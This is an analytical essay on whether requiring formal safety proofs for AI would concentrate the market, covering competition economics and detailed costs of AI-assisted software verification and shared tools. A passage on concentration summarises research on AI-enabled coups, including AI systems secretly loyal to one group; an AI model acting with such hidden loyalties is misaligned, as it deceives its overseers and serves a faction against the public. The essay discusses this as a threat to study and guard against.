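Vipra and Korinek, who expect the market for the best models to tend towards monopoly anyway, want competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products that others build on its models. They also want regulators to set standards for safety and quality, because customers with no alternative cannot leave a bad supplier. Their view that concentration makes safety rules more necessary does not imply that safety rules justify concentration.

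For now, AI developers face real competition, which could weaken if there were fewer of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds that language models have improved while their prices have fallen, and that developers have repeatedly contested the lead. It still sees serious structural risks to competition in AI.

Concentration also lets one fault do damage in many places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of models already support services in healthcare, finance and education. If 100 hospitals use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of a serious fault this year, there is a 1% chance that all 100 have the problem at once. If they use ten models with independent faults, about as many hospitals are affected on average, but the chance that all of them fail together is almost zero, and patients can go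 elsewhere.

Having more developers doesn't guarantee that their systems will have different faults. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models can process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. A proof requirement could make shared weaknesses more common if developers shared world models to save money. An error in a shared model of a hospital sensor, for example, would make every proof that relied on it misleading, however many companies used it. Sharing designs could also make racing worse, since *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe systems when their technologies are similar. But it also finds that competing firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience.

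A regulator may find a few large companies harder to control than many small ones. If a model runs hospital and payment systems, switching it off would hurt the public, so its developer has little reason to expect the regulator to do it. Buhl and colleagues warn that when developers choose how to show that their systems are safe, regulators may rely more on the industry and build less expertise of their own. They add that subjective reviews leave more room for undue favours. A proof requirement would still need subjective review of the specification.

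The most serious objection is that a few developers could gain power over governments as well as customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that concentration can give a few technology companies great power over how AI is developed and used. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. Two of the dangers it describes are exclusive access to the most capable systems, and systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group.

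Fewer developers would make exclusive access more likely. A proof requirement could help with secret loyalties if the specification ruled them out, but such a specification would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. A rule that covered only systems sold to the public would also miss a company that kept its best model for itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies already have more capable systems internally than the public can use.

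### When safety pressure helps entrants

Safety pressure can also make a market less concentrated when it falls harder on incumbents, as Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) show in *Safety vs. Performance*.

In the paper's model, an incumbent and an entrant each train a system on examples. A company can label each example with the most useful answer or the safest one. Labeling more examples with the useful answer improves performance but causes more safety violations. A company that exceeds its limit on violations damages its reputation. The incumbent has the stricter limit because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely. Customers choose the system that performs best, and the paper examines how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent.

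The systems use linear regression, a simple statistical method that often predicts how larger models improve with data. Let α be the share of examples with useful labels and *L* the amount of conflict between usefulness and safety. With unlimited data:

performance loss = (1 − α)²L

safety violation = α²L

If *L* = 1 and the incumbent's limit on violations is 0.64, the incumbent cannot raise α above 0.8. Its performance loss therefore never falls below 0.04, however much data it collects. An entrant with no limit can set α to 1. Its loss eventually falls below 0.04 as it gathers data, so it can beat an incumbent that has unlimited data.

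If the entrant has a limit of 0.81, it can raise α to 0.9, which lowers its minimum possible loss to 0.01. It can still win, but its potential advantage shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, so it needs more data. With a value estimated from language models, halving the advantage multiplies the data needed by about 8 at first, and by 15 or more once the advantage is small.

A uniform proof requirement would hold both companies to the same limit. If that limit is 0.64, neither can get its loss below 0.04, so the entrant has no potential advantage. It can never catch an incumbent with unlimited data, and to match an incumbent with finite data, it needs just as much data. It must also pay for the proof. The entrant would keep some advantage if the proof standard were looser than what the public already expects of the incumbent. For example, if the proof limit were 0.81 for everyone and public pressure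 still held the incumbent to 0.64, the entrant's advantage would be 0.03.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that entrants in their model succeed by being less safe, which leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". Exempting small developers would restore both their advantage and this danger. The paper therefore gives little support to the claim that strict rules help competition, unless the rules are stricter for incumbents.

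The result also depends on a conflict between usefulness and safety. If one system could be perfect at both, an incumbent with unlimited data could keep all its customers. The model does not show whether an entrant would survive after its first success.

### Number or conduct

Much of the disagreement is about whether the number of developers or their conduct causes the risk. Even without a race, each extra developer adds another chance of an accident. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk is about 5% with five developers and 39% with 50. But if proofs cut each developer's chance to 0.01%, the total risk with 50 developers is 0.5%, about a tenth of the risk from five developers without proofs.

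People who trust safety proofs to catch the main dangers have little reason to want fewer developers, and should try to keep as many as possible. People who expect proofs to miss those dangers have more reason to want fewer, but a proof requirement is a strange way to achieve that, since a government could limit the number of developers directly without making anyone pay for a proof.

A developer's position in the race may also affect how carefully it works. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player experiment on human decisions, with the finding stated in the title. A proof requirement that incumbents could meet sooner than others would make the leaders more secure, but companies that fell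 behind would have more reason to take risks on anything the proof didn't cover.

### Whether concentration can be undone

Supporters of strict rules can argue that a mistake about competition is easier to correct than a mistake about safety. A government can repeal a rule, break up a company or fund new developers, but it cannot reverse human extinction. By this reasoning, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could justify many years of high prices.

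The argument is weaker if the surviving companies gain enough power to block the correction, for example by lobbying to keep the rule. In the worst case, a group that used AI to take control of a government would not allow the rule to be repealed. Extinction and permanent rule by a few people are both irreversible, so the choice depends on how likely each is with and without the requirement. Nobody has a reliable estimate of those probabilities.

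A commentary from the Civitas Institute, a think tank, presents the view that protection from competition harms the public equally whether it comes from regulation or from companies combining. Even if the harm is equal, lawmakers can make a rule expire after, say, five years unless they vote to renew it, whereas a monopoly based on high training costs has no expiry date. But the rule's expiry would not bring back the companies it had closed. Their engineers would have other jobs, and new entrants would face incumbents with five more years of customers and data.

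## What a proof costs, by hand and with AI

How much a proof requirement would hurt small developers depends mainly on what a proof costs. Nobody has proved a broad safety property of a large AI model, so the best evidence on cost comes from proofs about ordinary software. Experts used to write these by hand, at great expense. During 2026, AI took over much of the writing, and the price of many individual proofs fell to a few dollars or less.

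### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so a fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a test of seL4 on a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Attackers were given full control of one part of the helicopter's software but could not break into the rest.

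The first proof took about 20 person-years over four years and ran to more than 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a working day, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If each expert costs $250,000 a year with overheads, 20 person-years cost $5 million, the price assumed in the earlier examples.

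Most of this work went into connecting the kernel's abstract specification, which describes what each operation should do, to its C code, which describes how the machine does it. The team wrote a detailed design in between, then proved that the design follows the specification and that the code follows the design. To do this, they had to prove thousands of small facts. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if the kernel's memory contains no references to objects that no longer exist, swapping two access permissions does not create any.

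In its 2009 paper on the kernel, the seL4 team attributed about 9 of the 20 person-years to tools, libraries and methods, and the other 11 to seL4 itself. It expected a second, similar kernel to take about 6 person-years. Later projects could therefore reuse much of the original work, as supporters of shared costs would hope, but 6 person-years would still cost $1.5 million. Klein and colleagues estimate that verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, though less than traditional certification of high-security software.

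### Proof size and specification size

Klein and colleagues also looked for patterns that would let a manager predict the cost of a proof. They found three in the seL4 project:

- The length of the specification grows in proportion to the length of the code.
- The effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.
- The length of a theorem's proof grows with the square of the size of its statement, measured by how many definitions the statement depends on.

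The last of these patterns means that a theorem that depends on 20 definitions needs a proof about four times as long as one that depends on 10. Together, the patterns suggest that doubling the size of a specification might quadruple the proof effort.

This matters for the exponent *b* in the formula F = a·C^b, which sets how fast the cost of a proof grows with the developer's budget. If specifications grew in line with budgets, *b* would be 2, and large developers would pay a larger share of their budgets than small ones. But a specification may grow much more slowly than a budget. The table shows what a developer with $10 million would pay, assuming that effort grows with the square of the specification's size and that a developer with $1 billion pays $5 million, or 0.5% of its budget.

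| How much longer the large developer's specification is | *b* | Small developer's proof | Share of its $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length | 0 | $5 million | 50% |
| 4 times | 0.6 | $312,500 | 3.1% |
| 10 times | 1 | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 times | 2 | $500 | 0.005% |

The small developer is worse off unless the specification of a system with 100 times the budget is at least 10 times as long. Such a large difference in length seems unlikely for most AI products, because large developers spend much of their extra money on computing power for training, which doesn't lengthen the specification.

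The square law also describes only single theorems, so a project that grows by adding theorems of the same size needs proportionally more proof. Klein and colleagues had to leave irrelevant details out of the theorem statements to get a good fit. A later study of about 200 projects in a public archive of proofs found the pattern in only about 50, though software projects were prominent among those. Klein and colleagues do not claim to have a model that predicts costs. Their results therefore give little reason to expect a proof requirement to burden large developers more than small ones.

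### What AI could prove in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, tested how well language models could write verified programs (*A Benchmark for Vericoding*, 2025). They collected 12,504 formal specifications, most of them for a single function, and asked each model for a program and a proof that it met the specification. When the proof checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total. Success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass many steps to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof has to spell out more of the argument. On the related task of proving an existing program correct in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

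Real systems are harder to verify than single functions because each proof relies on hundreds of facts specific to the project. GPT-4 set the earlier record on seL4 by proving 27% of 340 selected theorems. Two groups beat that record in 2026 with small models they had trained on seL4's proofs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of what it did. The model proved 52% of 660 theorems that were kept out of the training data. It has only 7 billion parameters, so it can run on a company's own computers.

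He and colleagues used a model to suggest one proof step at a time. Their software repaired faulty suggestions, searched for counterexamples to rule out dead ends, and passed the remainder to an older automatic prover. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. When experts worked with it, they did 71% less proof writing on average.

General coding agents then did better without special training. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones, with up to 30 retries per theorem and no internet access. The model proved all 4,257 theorems in about 380 hours, 79% on the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had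 proved about one in eight.

Opus 4.7 may have seen the original Iris proofs in training, but Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from them except in trivial cases. They also gave it 72 theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved all of those too. However, human experts had already chosen the definitions and broken the subject into theorems of manageable size, which is a large part of the work in a new project.

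### A kernel in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days from idea to completion. AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, and other tools generated a further 330,000. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

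The AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, and the team also rented several cloud computers. Subscriptions are much cheaper than paying for each use, so the subscription cost understates the price of the computation. The agents reread about 172 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the provider had stored from earlier requests, which alone would cost $86,000 at $0.50 per million tokens.

The two researchers' time was probably the largest expense. They typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Most prompts were short orders to finish a particular proof, but in the longer ones the researchers chose which abstractions to use or rejected the agents' ideas. If both worked full days throughout, the project took a little under one person-year, which would cost about $230,000 at the salary assumed above. That is about a twentieth of the cost of the first seL4 proof.

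The two projects are not fully comparable. The seL4 team had to develop much of its own method, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could draw on many years of later research. Their proof covers hardware details that seL4's leaves out, but it doesn't show that the kernel will eventually respond to a command or that one program cannot leak data to another. Both researchers are experts in this kind of work, and a start-up might not find anyone equally good.

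Keeping the proof up to date took little of the agents' time. The team updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6. A typical update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time, while the longest took 12 hours because the specification had changed too. The 25 updates the team could measure took 1.8% of the agents' total time on the project. If a $5 million proof followed the same pattern, an average update would cost about $3,600, far below the $500,000 assumed in the earlier example of monthly renewals. A start-up that changed its code often would benefit most, but these updates were to an ordinary program and did not involve retraining a neural network.

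### The price of each proof

A proof assistant breaks a large proof into separate goals, so one can estimate a project's cost by multiplying the number of goals by the cost of proving each one. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the seL4 kernel. Its proof has about 70,000 goals, or 140,000 if one counts every version the team wrote as the code and specification changed. Another AI prover had cost an average of $12.60 per problem on several benchmarks. At that price, proving seL4 with AI would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million.

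This is an extrapolation, since nobody ran the prover on the whole kernel. The $12.60 price is also out of date. Xu and colleagues built an agent that edits a proof as a tree of goals rather than as a text file, so the model doesn't have to keep finding its place. On problems that both agents could solve, theirs cost between a half and a fifth as much as one from Amazon, after correcting for differences in how the two reused stored text.

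Prices fell further in the autumn. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 1,007 programs from programming competitions, each with a specification. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model could prove only 14% of the programs correct, with one attempt at each. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems that came from these programs, with repeated attempts, in 35 hours and at a cost of $1,792. A repeat run used GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and turned to Opus only when Luna failed. The recorded cost fell to $643, but this leaves out some sessions for which no cost was recorded.

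The group works for a company that sells verification, but anyone can rerun the checker on its proofs. A more serious limit is that the programs are short and came with specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' software, where someone must write the specification from scratch.

Cheap models can do much of this work. In a test for *Numina Fuse* (2026), a system that turns mathematics into Lean, prices varied more than tenfold between models of similar accuracy. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, proved 49 of 52 theorems for about $0.40 each. Kan and colleagues found that the same model did about as well as Opus 4.7 on short proofs, though it took seven times as long, and that it often failed on proofs of more than about 50 lines. Managing the models better also saves money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem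 Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 31% from a scheduler that chooses which goals to attempt next and which specialised agent to use.

The table shows what 70,000 proofs would cost at each price.

| Test | Share proved | Fee per proof | Fee for 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' estimate for seL4 | Not tested | $12.60 | $882,000 |
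| Xu and colleagues' agent, short but difficult programs | 89.2% | $3.90 | $273,000 |
| Xu and colleagues' agent, real C programs | 97.7% | $1.50 | $105,000 |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Opus alone | 100% | $1.35 | $95,000 |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, cheaper model first | 100% | $0.49 | $34,000 |
| *Numina Fuse*, Kimi K2.6 | 94% | $0.40 | $28,000 |

These tests differ in difficulty, so the table gives only a rough range. The figures for Xu and colleagues' agent also leave out money spent on failed attempts.

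Even a few failures matter because a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole verified programs, counts only complete solutions for this reason. If a requirement is unproved, the program might violate it. Suppose AI proves 97.7% of 70,000 goals for $105,000, leaving 1,610 unproved. If each of those takes an expert a day, finishing them requires more than seven years of expert work and costs about $1.8 million, about 17 times the AI's fee. Raising the success rate from 97.7% to 100% could save far more than another fall in fees. AI has reached 100% on several sets of theorems, including the Iris library, but a company starting a new project cannot know in advance whether AI will prove every goal.

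The cost also depends on whether the proof needs a new idea. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Willison, the agents found the answer in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then needed only 17 more to write the proof in Lean and check it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours of labour. That estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalise as a page from an undergraduate textbook. The 17 hours are elapsed time, not labour, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much cheaper the AI was.

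OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Most proofs about software are long but don't require solving an open research problem. If a developer had to solve one to prove its system safe, it might face a similar bill, which a large company could pay much more easily than a small one.

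### The budget example with AI prices

The first row of this table repeats the earlier example, in which two developers need the same $5 million proof. The other rows use the AI fees.

| Price of the proof | Share of a $10 million budget | Share of a $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, by hand | 50% | 0.5% |
| $1.8 million, high estimate for seL4 | 18% | 0.18% |
| $0.9 million, low estimate for seL4 | 9% | 0.09% |
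| $105,000, at $1.50 per goal | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The small developer's share is 100 times the large developer's in every row, because cheaper proofs lower *a* in the formula and leave *b* unchanged. But the difference between the two shares matters more to competition than the ratio, because it is roughly the extra cost the small developer has to recover from its customers. That difference falls from 49.5% of its budget to between 9% and 18%, and then to about 1%. An investor might well refuse to fund a company with an 18% disadvantage but would hardly notice one of 1%.

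These figures include only the fees for using the AI. If the xv6 project is typical, the salaries of the people who direct the agents would add about $230,000, or 2.3% of the small developer's budget. The remaining costs are for the work that AI has done least to replace.

### Specifications

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs less work to produce but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them. Someone still has to review the specification, though in the best case the review is quick. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who reads a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of AI-written code.

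Specifications of larger systems are longer. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor, most of which came from a standard model. A reviewer who read only 20 lines of the project's definitions an hour would take about six weeks and cost roughly $30,000. A small company could afford that, but kernels are an easy case because engineers have agreed for decades on what a kernel should do.

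Even so, the xv6 project shows how a specification can go wrong. A Unix program can stop another program by giving the kernel that program's number. In xv6, a request to stop program number zero marked an unused slot, so the next program to use it would die as soon as it started. The fault broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it only because they had to write down what the command was supposed to do, and the result looked odd. An agent told to describe the existing code might have written the odd behaviour into the specification and then proved that the code met it.

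AI is getting better at writing specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes them for about $0.62 per program. For comparison, it cites a program that reads security certificates, which took five months to specify and prove by hand. On a benchmark of competition programs, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification from an English description 48% of the time, compared with 92% for the program itself.

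Specifications are unlikely to improve as quickly as proofs did. An AI prover can keep trying because the checker rejects every mistake, but no program can reject a clear, consistent specification of the wrong property. The benchmark could grade GPT-5.5's specifications only because it included test cases that humans had already judged right or wrong. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of their own specifications by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

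One partial check on a specification is to prove further facts about it. The seL4 team proved that its specification prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission. These properties are much shorter than the specification, and people can judge them more easily. Making proofs easier to produce makes this check easier too, as long as somebody can think of the right properties to prove.

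### World models

For xv6, the world model is a description of the processor, memory, disk and other devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare it with an emulator (a program that imitates the hardware) and two real processor designs, and found 35 differences. In the model, for example, a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, but the emulated disk sometimes did not.

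Once the researchers had corrected the model, the agents could repair the proof, which took them between 48 minutes and 11 hours for each of the three changes to the standard processor model. AI has therefore made it quick to redo a proof after someone finds an error in the world model. AI can also help write the tests, as it did here, but the tests need something real to compare the model with.

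A developer can buy a processor and run 77 tests on it in a few days, but a medical adviser's world model would have to describe how patients follow advice, which a company can learn only from trials or experience. The cost of learning this is fixed, so it would weigh more heavily on a small developer. It may also rise for all developers as proofs get cheaper, because a regulator could then reasonably ask for a more realistic world model.

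### Neural networks

None of the proofs above is about a neural network. A network's code is short, but its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training. Nobody designed those numbers, so a prover has no design to work from.

Most verifiers were built for networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. To prove that no allowed input gives a bad output, a verifier can consider both cases for each unit. A network with 300 units then has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance of it quickly. Their verifier, Reluplex, could still prove useful properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters.

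Newer verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating a range for each unit. This is fast, but the ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a number *x* lies between 0 and 1 and one unit computes *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer until the verifier cannot rule out a bad output that never occurs. It then has to split some units into cases.

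An annual competition for these tools gives an idea of how large a network they can attempt. Its 2022 and 2023 editions included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the 2023 edition, which share their basic design with language models, had fewer than 100,000 parameters. Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

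The properties are also very narrow. A typical task is to check whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the label the network gives it. The result applies only to that photograph. A safety proof for a chatbot would have to cover every conversation anyone might have with it, and no verifier comes close to that.

If a law required proofs about networks themselves, *b* could be well above 1, since larger budgets usually buy larger networks. The law would then be hardest on the biggest developers. For now, only companies that sold very small networks could comply, so the law would keep every large language model off the market.

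Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by converting the network into verified code. The results of 2026 make half of their plan more believable, because AI can now write verified code cheaply once it has a specification. But those results don't show that ordinary code can do what a large language model does. That seems plausible for a program that controls a pump or translates between programming languages, but there is little evidence for it for a general assistant.

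A developer could instead keep the network and put a verified program around it. The xv6 proof, for example, covers a sandbox in which a user can run an unverified program. The theorem guarantees that the program cannot damage the kernel or modify files other than those it inherits access to, but it does not cover what the program displays on the screen. Similarly, a verified program could stop an AI medical adviser from ordering more than 10 milligrams of a painkiller, but not from telling a patient to take more.

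Such a wrapper costs about the same whatever the size of the network inside, so *b* would be close to 0, which favours large developers. But at late-2026 prices, a wrapper about as complex as xv6 would cost a small developer a few hundred thousand dollars, and a simpler one much less.

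## Whether shared verification tools reach small developers

Cheaper proofs help a small developer only if it can use the same provers, libraries and compilers as a large one. These tools are expensive to build and approve but cost almost nothing to copy, so in principle everyone could share them. Software companies have already tried sharing compilers for cars, aircraft and power stations, as well as encryption software.

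### One certificate, hundreds of users

OpenSSL is a free library that many programs use to encrypt data. US federal agencies and their contractors generally have to use encryption software that meets a government standard called FIPS 140. A commercial laboratory tests the software, and a government office reviews the results and issues a certificate. The certificate covers only the combinations of processor and operating system it lists. This process relies on testing rather than proof, but like proof, it has a high fixed cost and a result that others can reuse.

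To keep validation manageable, OpenSSL's developers put the most important functions into a separate module about one-sixth the size of the full library. Competing vendors still challenged the first validation. The government awarded a certificate in January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. It issued another in March that nobody could use, and a usable one in February 2007.

According to Wheeler's *Case Study* (2013), many organisations wanted a new certificate when the module needed an update, but each waited for somebody else to pay because anyone could use the result for free. The wait ended when DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for two platforms. More than 12 sponsors eventually joined, most of them to add platforms of their own. The work took 18 months instead of the planned 12, and by August 2013 the certificate covered 63 platforms.

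OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2015) reports that hundreds of software vendors used the project's validated module directly, and estimates that validating a new one cost about a third of a million dollars and took two or more years. A vendor that wanted a certificate in its own name could copy the validated module. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, told users on a mailing list that he had offered a package for this at $30,000 on two simple platforms. Reuse at that price cost about 90% less than a new validation, and vendors that were happy with OpenSSL's own certificate paid nothing.

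The savings did not solve the funding problem. If 200 vendors would each save $30,000 by sharing a new certificate, together they would save $6 million, about 18 times what the certificate costs, but no single vendor would save enough to cover that cost alone.

### When the code changed

OpenSSL restructured its code for version 1.1, released in 2016, and the old module was incompatible with it. Federal agencies could not legally use the newer, more secure version, according to Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016). SafeLogic planned to sponsor a new validation but struggled to raise the money. OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2017) reports that Oracle then pledged enough to start the work, at a time when the Linux Foundation had temporarily stopped its support. OpenSSL did not get a new module validated until version 3.0, about a decade after the 2012 certificate.

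Small bills could also threaten the arrangement. When the government retired an old method of generating random numbers at the end of 2015, keeping the module in use required a $1,250 payment. In *FIPS 140-2 X9.31 RNG transition expenses*, Marquess asked corporate users to cover it and said that a year of work on the standard had brought in no income.

Delays have continued. Validation of version 3.1.2 began in 2022 and ended in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). A month later, OpenSSL released version 3.5, which added encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* listed version 3.5.4 as still under review in August 2026, ten months after OpenSSL announced its submission.

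A small firm can therefore reuse the certificate cheaply if it wants the approved version on an approved platform, but it has to pay if it needs another platform. In 2023 OpenSSL began offering customers with premium support one free certificate a year in their own name, but charged them for any extra platforms. Money can also reduce uncertainty about timing. Marquess called the length of a validation impossible to predict and noted that a wealthy client could submit the same module more than once and use whichever approval came first.

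### Qualified compilers

A proof that source code is safe gives little assurance about the finished product if the compiler introduces errors. Developers of safety-critical systems therefore need qualified toolchains.

Ferrocene is a version of the main compiler for the programming language Rust that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD has qualified under standards for cars, industrial equipment and medical devices. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* gives the price as €25 a month or €240 a year per user, so a start-up with five engineers would pay €1,200 a year. eeNews Europe notes that pricing per user makes the compiler easier for small teams to try.

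Florian and Pietro explain in *Open Sourcing Ferrocene* that the compiler's source code and qualification material are also free to read and reuse. But a customer shows its own assessor signed copies of the qualification documents, which the company sells separately from the basic subscription. The company also does not accept code from the public, because every change has to meet the standards.

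Rust programs usually rely on ready-made functions in the language's core library, but TÜV SÜD has certified only some of them. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.02.0 now available!* reports that the number of certified functions rose from 2,903 to 5,169, and the company plans to add more based on customers' needs. A firm that uses an uncertified function has to make its own case that the function is safe. The library's certificates are for industrial equipment and cars, so the maker of a hospital pump would probably have more to justify than a carmaker.

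CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. The proof took 6 person-years and runs to 100,000 lines. Anyone can download the compiler, and research use is free. AbsInt, a German software company, has sold commercial licences since reaching an agreement with INRIA, the French institute where researchers developed CompCert. According to AbsInt's *Try CompCert now*, companies have to ask for a price.

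*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how much work the proof left for one customer, MTU Friedrichshafen, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. CompCert's proof assumes that the source program avoids certain errors, such as dividing by zero, so MTU used another AbsInt product, Astrée, to rule them out. The proof also doesn't cover the first and last stages of turning source code into a finished program, so MTU tested the first stage with a suite of sample programs and checked the last with a third tool. It also had to qualify the two extra tools.

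MTU had switched off its old compiler's optimisations because it did not trust them. With CompCert it could use optimisations, which cut the processor's worst-case workload by about 28%.

CompCert had to be qualified again before it could be used in another industry. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* carries AbsInt's announcement that the compiler was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on ATR passenger aircraft. For the first time, a developer of critical aviation software could use its compiler as evidence in place of some tests. AbsInt now sells a kit that reduces the work for later customers.

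| Shared tool | What others can reuse | Price | What a small firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL module | Approved encryption functions | Free, or once about $30,000 for a certificate in its own name | Pay for any platform not on the list |
| Ferrocene | Qualified compiler and part of its library | €240 per user per year | Justify uncertified functions and certify its product |
| CompCert | Proved translation from C | By quote; free for research | Check the stages outside the proof and certify its product |

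In a comment on *Ferrocene released as open source* on the technology news site LWN, farnz (2023) explains why the last column never disappears. Qualifying a compiler shows that it will not break a safe program, but somebody still has to show that the program is safe. AI could do much of that work under a proof requirement, though it could not for the firms in these examples.

### Who pays for the tools for AI

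Safeguarded AI is the largest public programme of this kind with a clear link to proof requirements. The British government funds it through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives the budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and is now its technical adviser.

The programme is building a toolkit with three main parts. The first is a common language for describing systems as different as computer programs and power grids. The second is a database of specifications and proofs that can reject any new theorem without a valid proof. The third is software that helps people write specifications and spot hidden assumptions. A small developer could use the whole toolkit without paying for a licence, although some ARIA-funded applications may be proprietary.

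In November 2025, ARIA took £18 million it had set aside to develop specialised AI that could use the toolkit and put it into the toolkit itself. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models from the leading companies were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He also expects those companies to train future models on the toolkit. Public money is therefore paying for the shared tools but not for a public prover, so a small developer will have to download a prover or rent one, perhaps from a competitor.

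The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which is close to a proof requirement. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this is less likely than before. She has shifted the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

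The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance after that date among the open questions. OpenSSL's history suggests that these matter as much as the initial grant, because a proof tool that nobody updates will soon stop working with new programming languages and chips.

Lean, the proof language behind many recent AI results, relies mainly on donations. A nonprofit called the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has maintained it since 2023, with $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) set a goal of making Lean self-sustaining within five years, or by 2028. In 2025, Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $10 million to Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics.

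Volunteers built most of Mathlib, and their time limits how quickly it can grow. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* reported a backlog of about 300 proposed additions. The initiative is Renaissance Philanthropy's project to speed up reviews by hiring professionals. AI could make the backlog worse by writing additions faster than people can review them. The checker confirms that each proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether a definition is right and useful to others.

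These two gifts total $15 million, which a large AI developer with a $1 billion budget could easily match. That would keep the tools free, but a company that paid most of the maintainers' salaries could steer them towards its own needs. Several smaller funders would protect entrants better, although each could more easily wait for the others to give.

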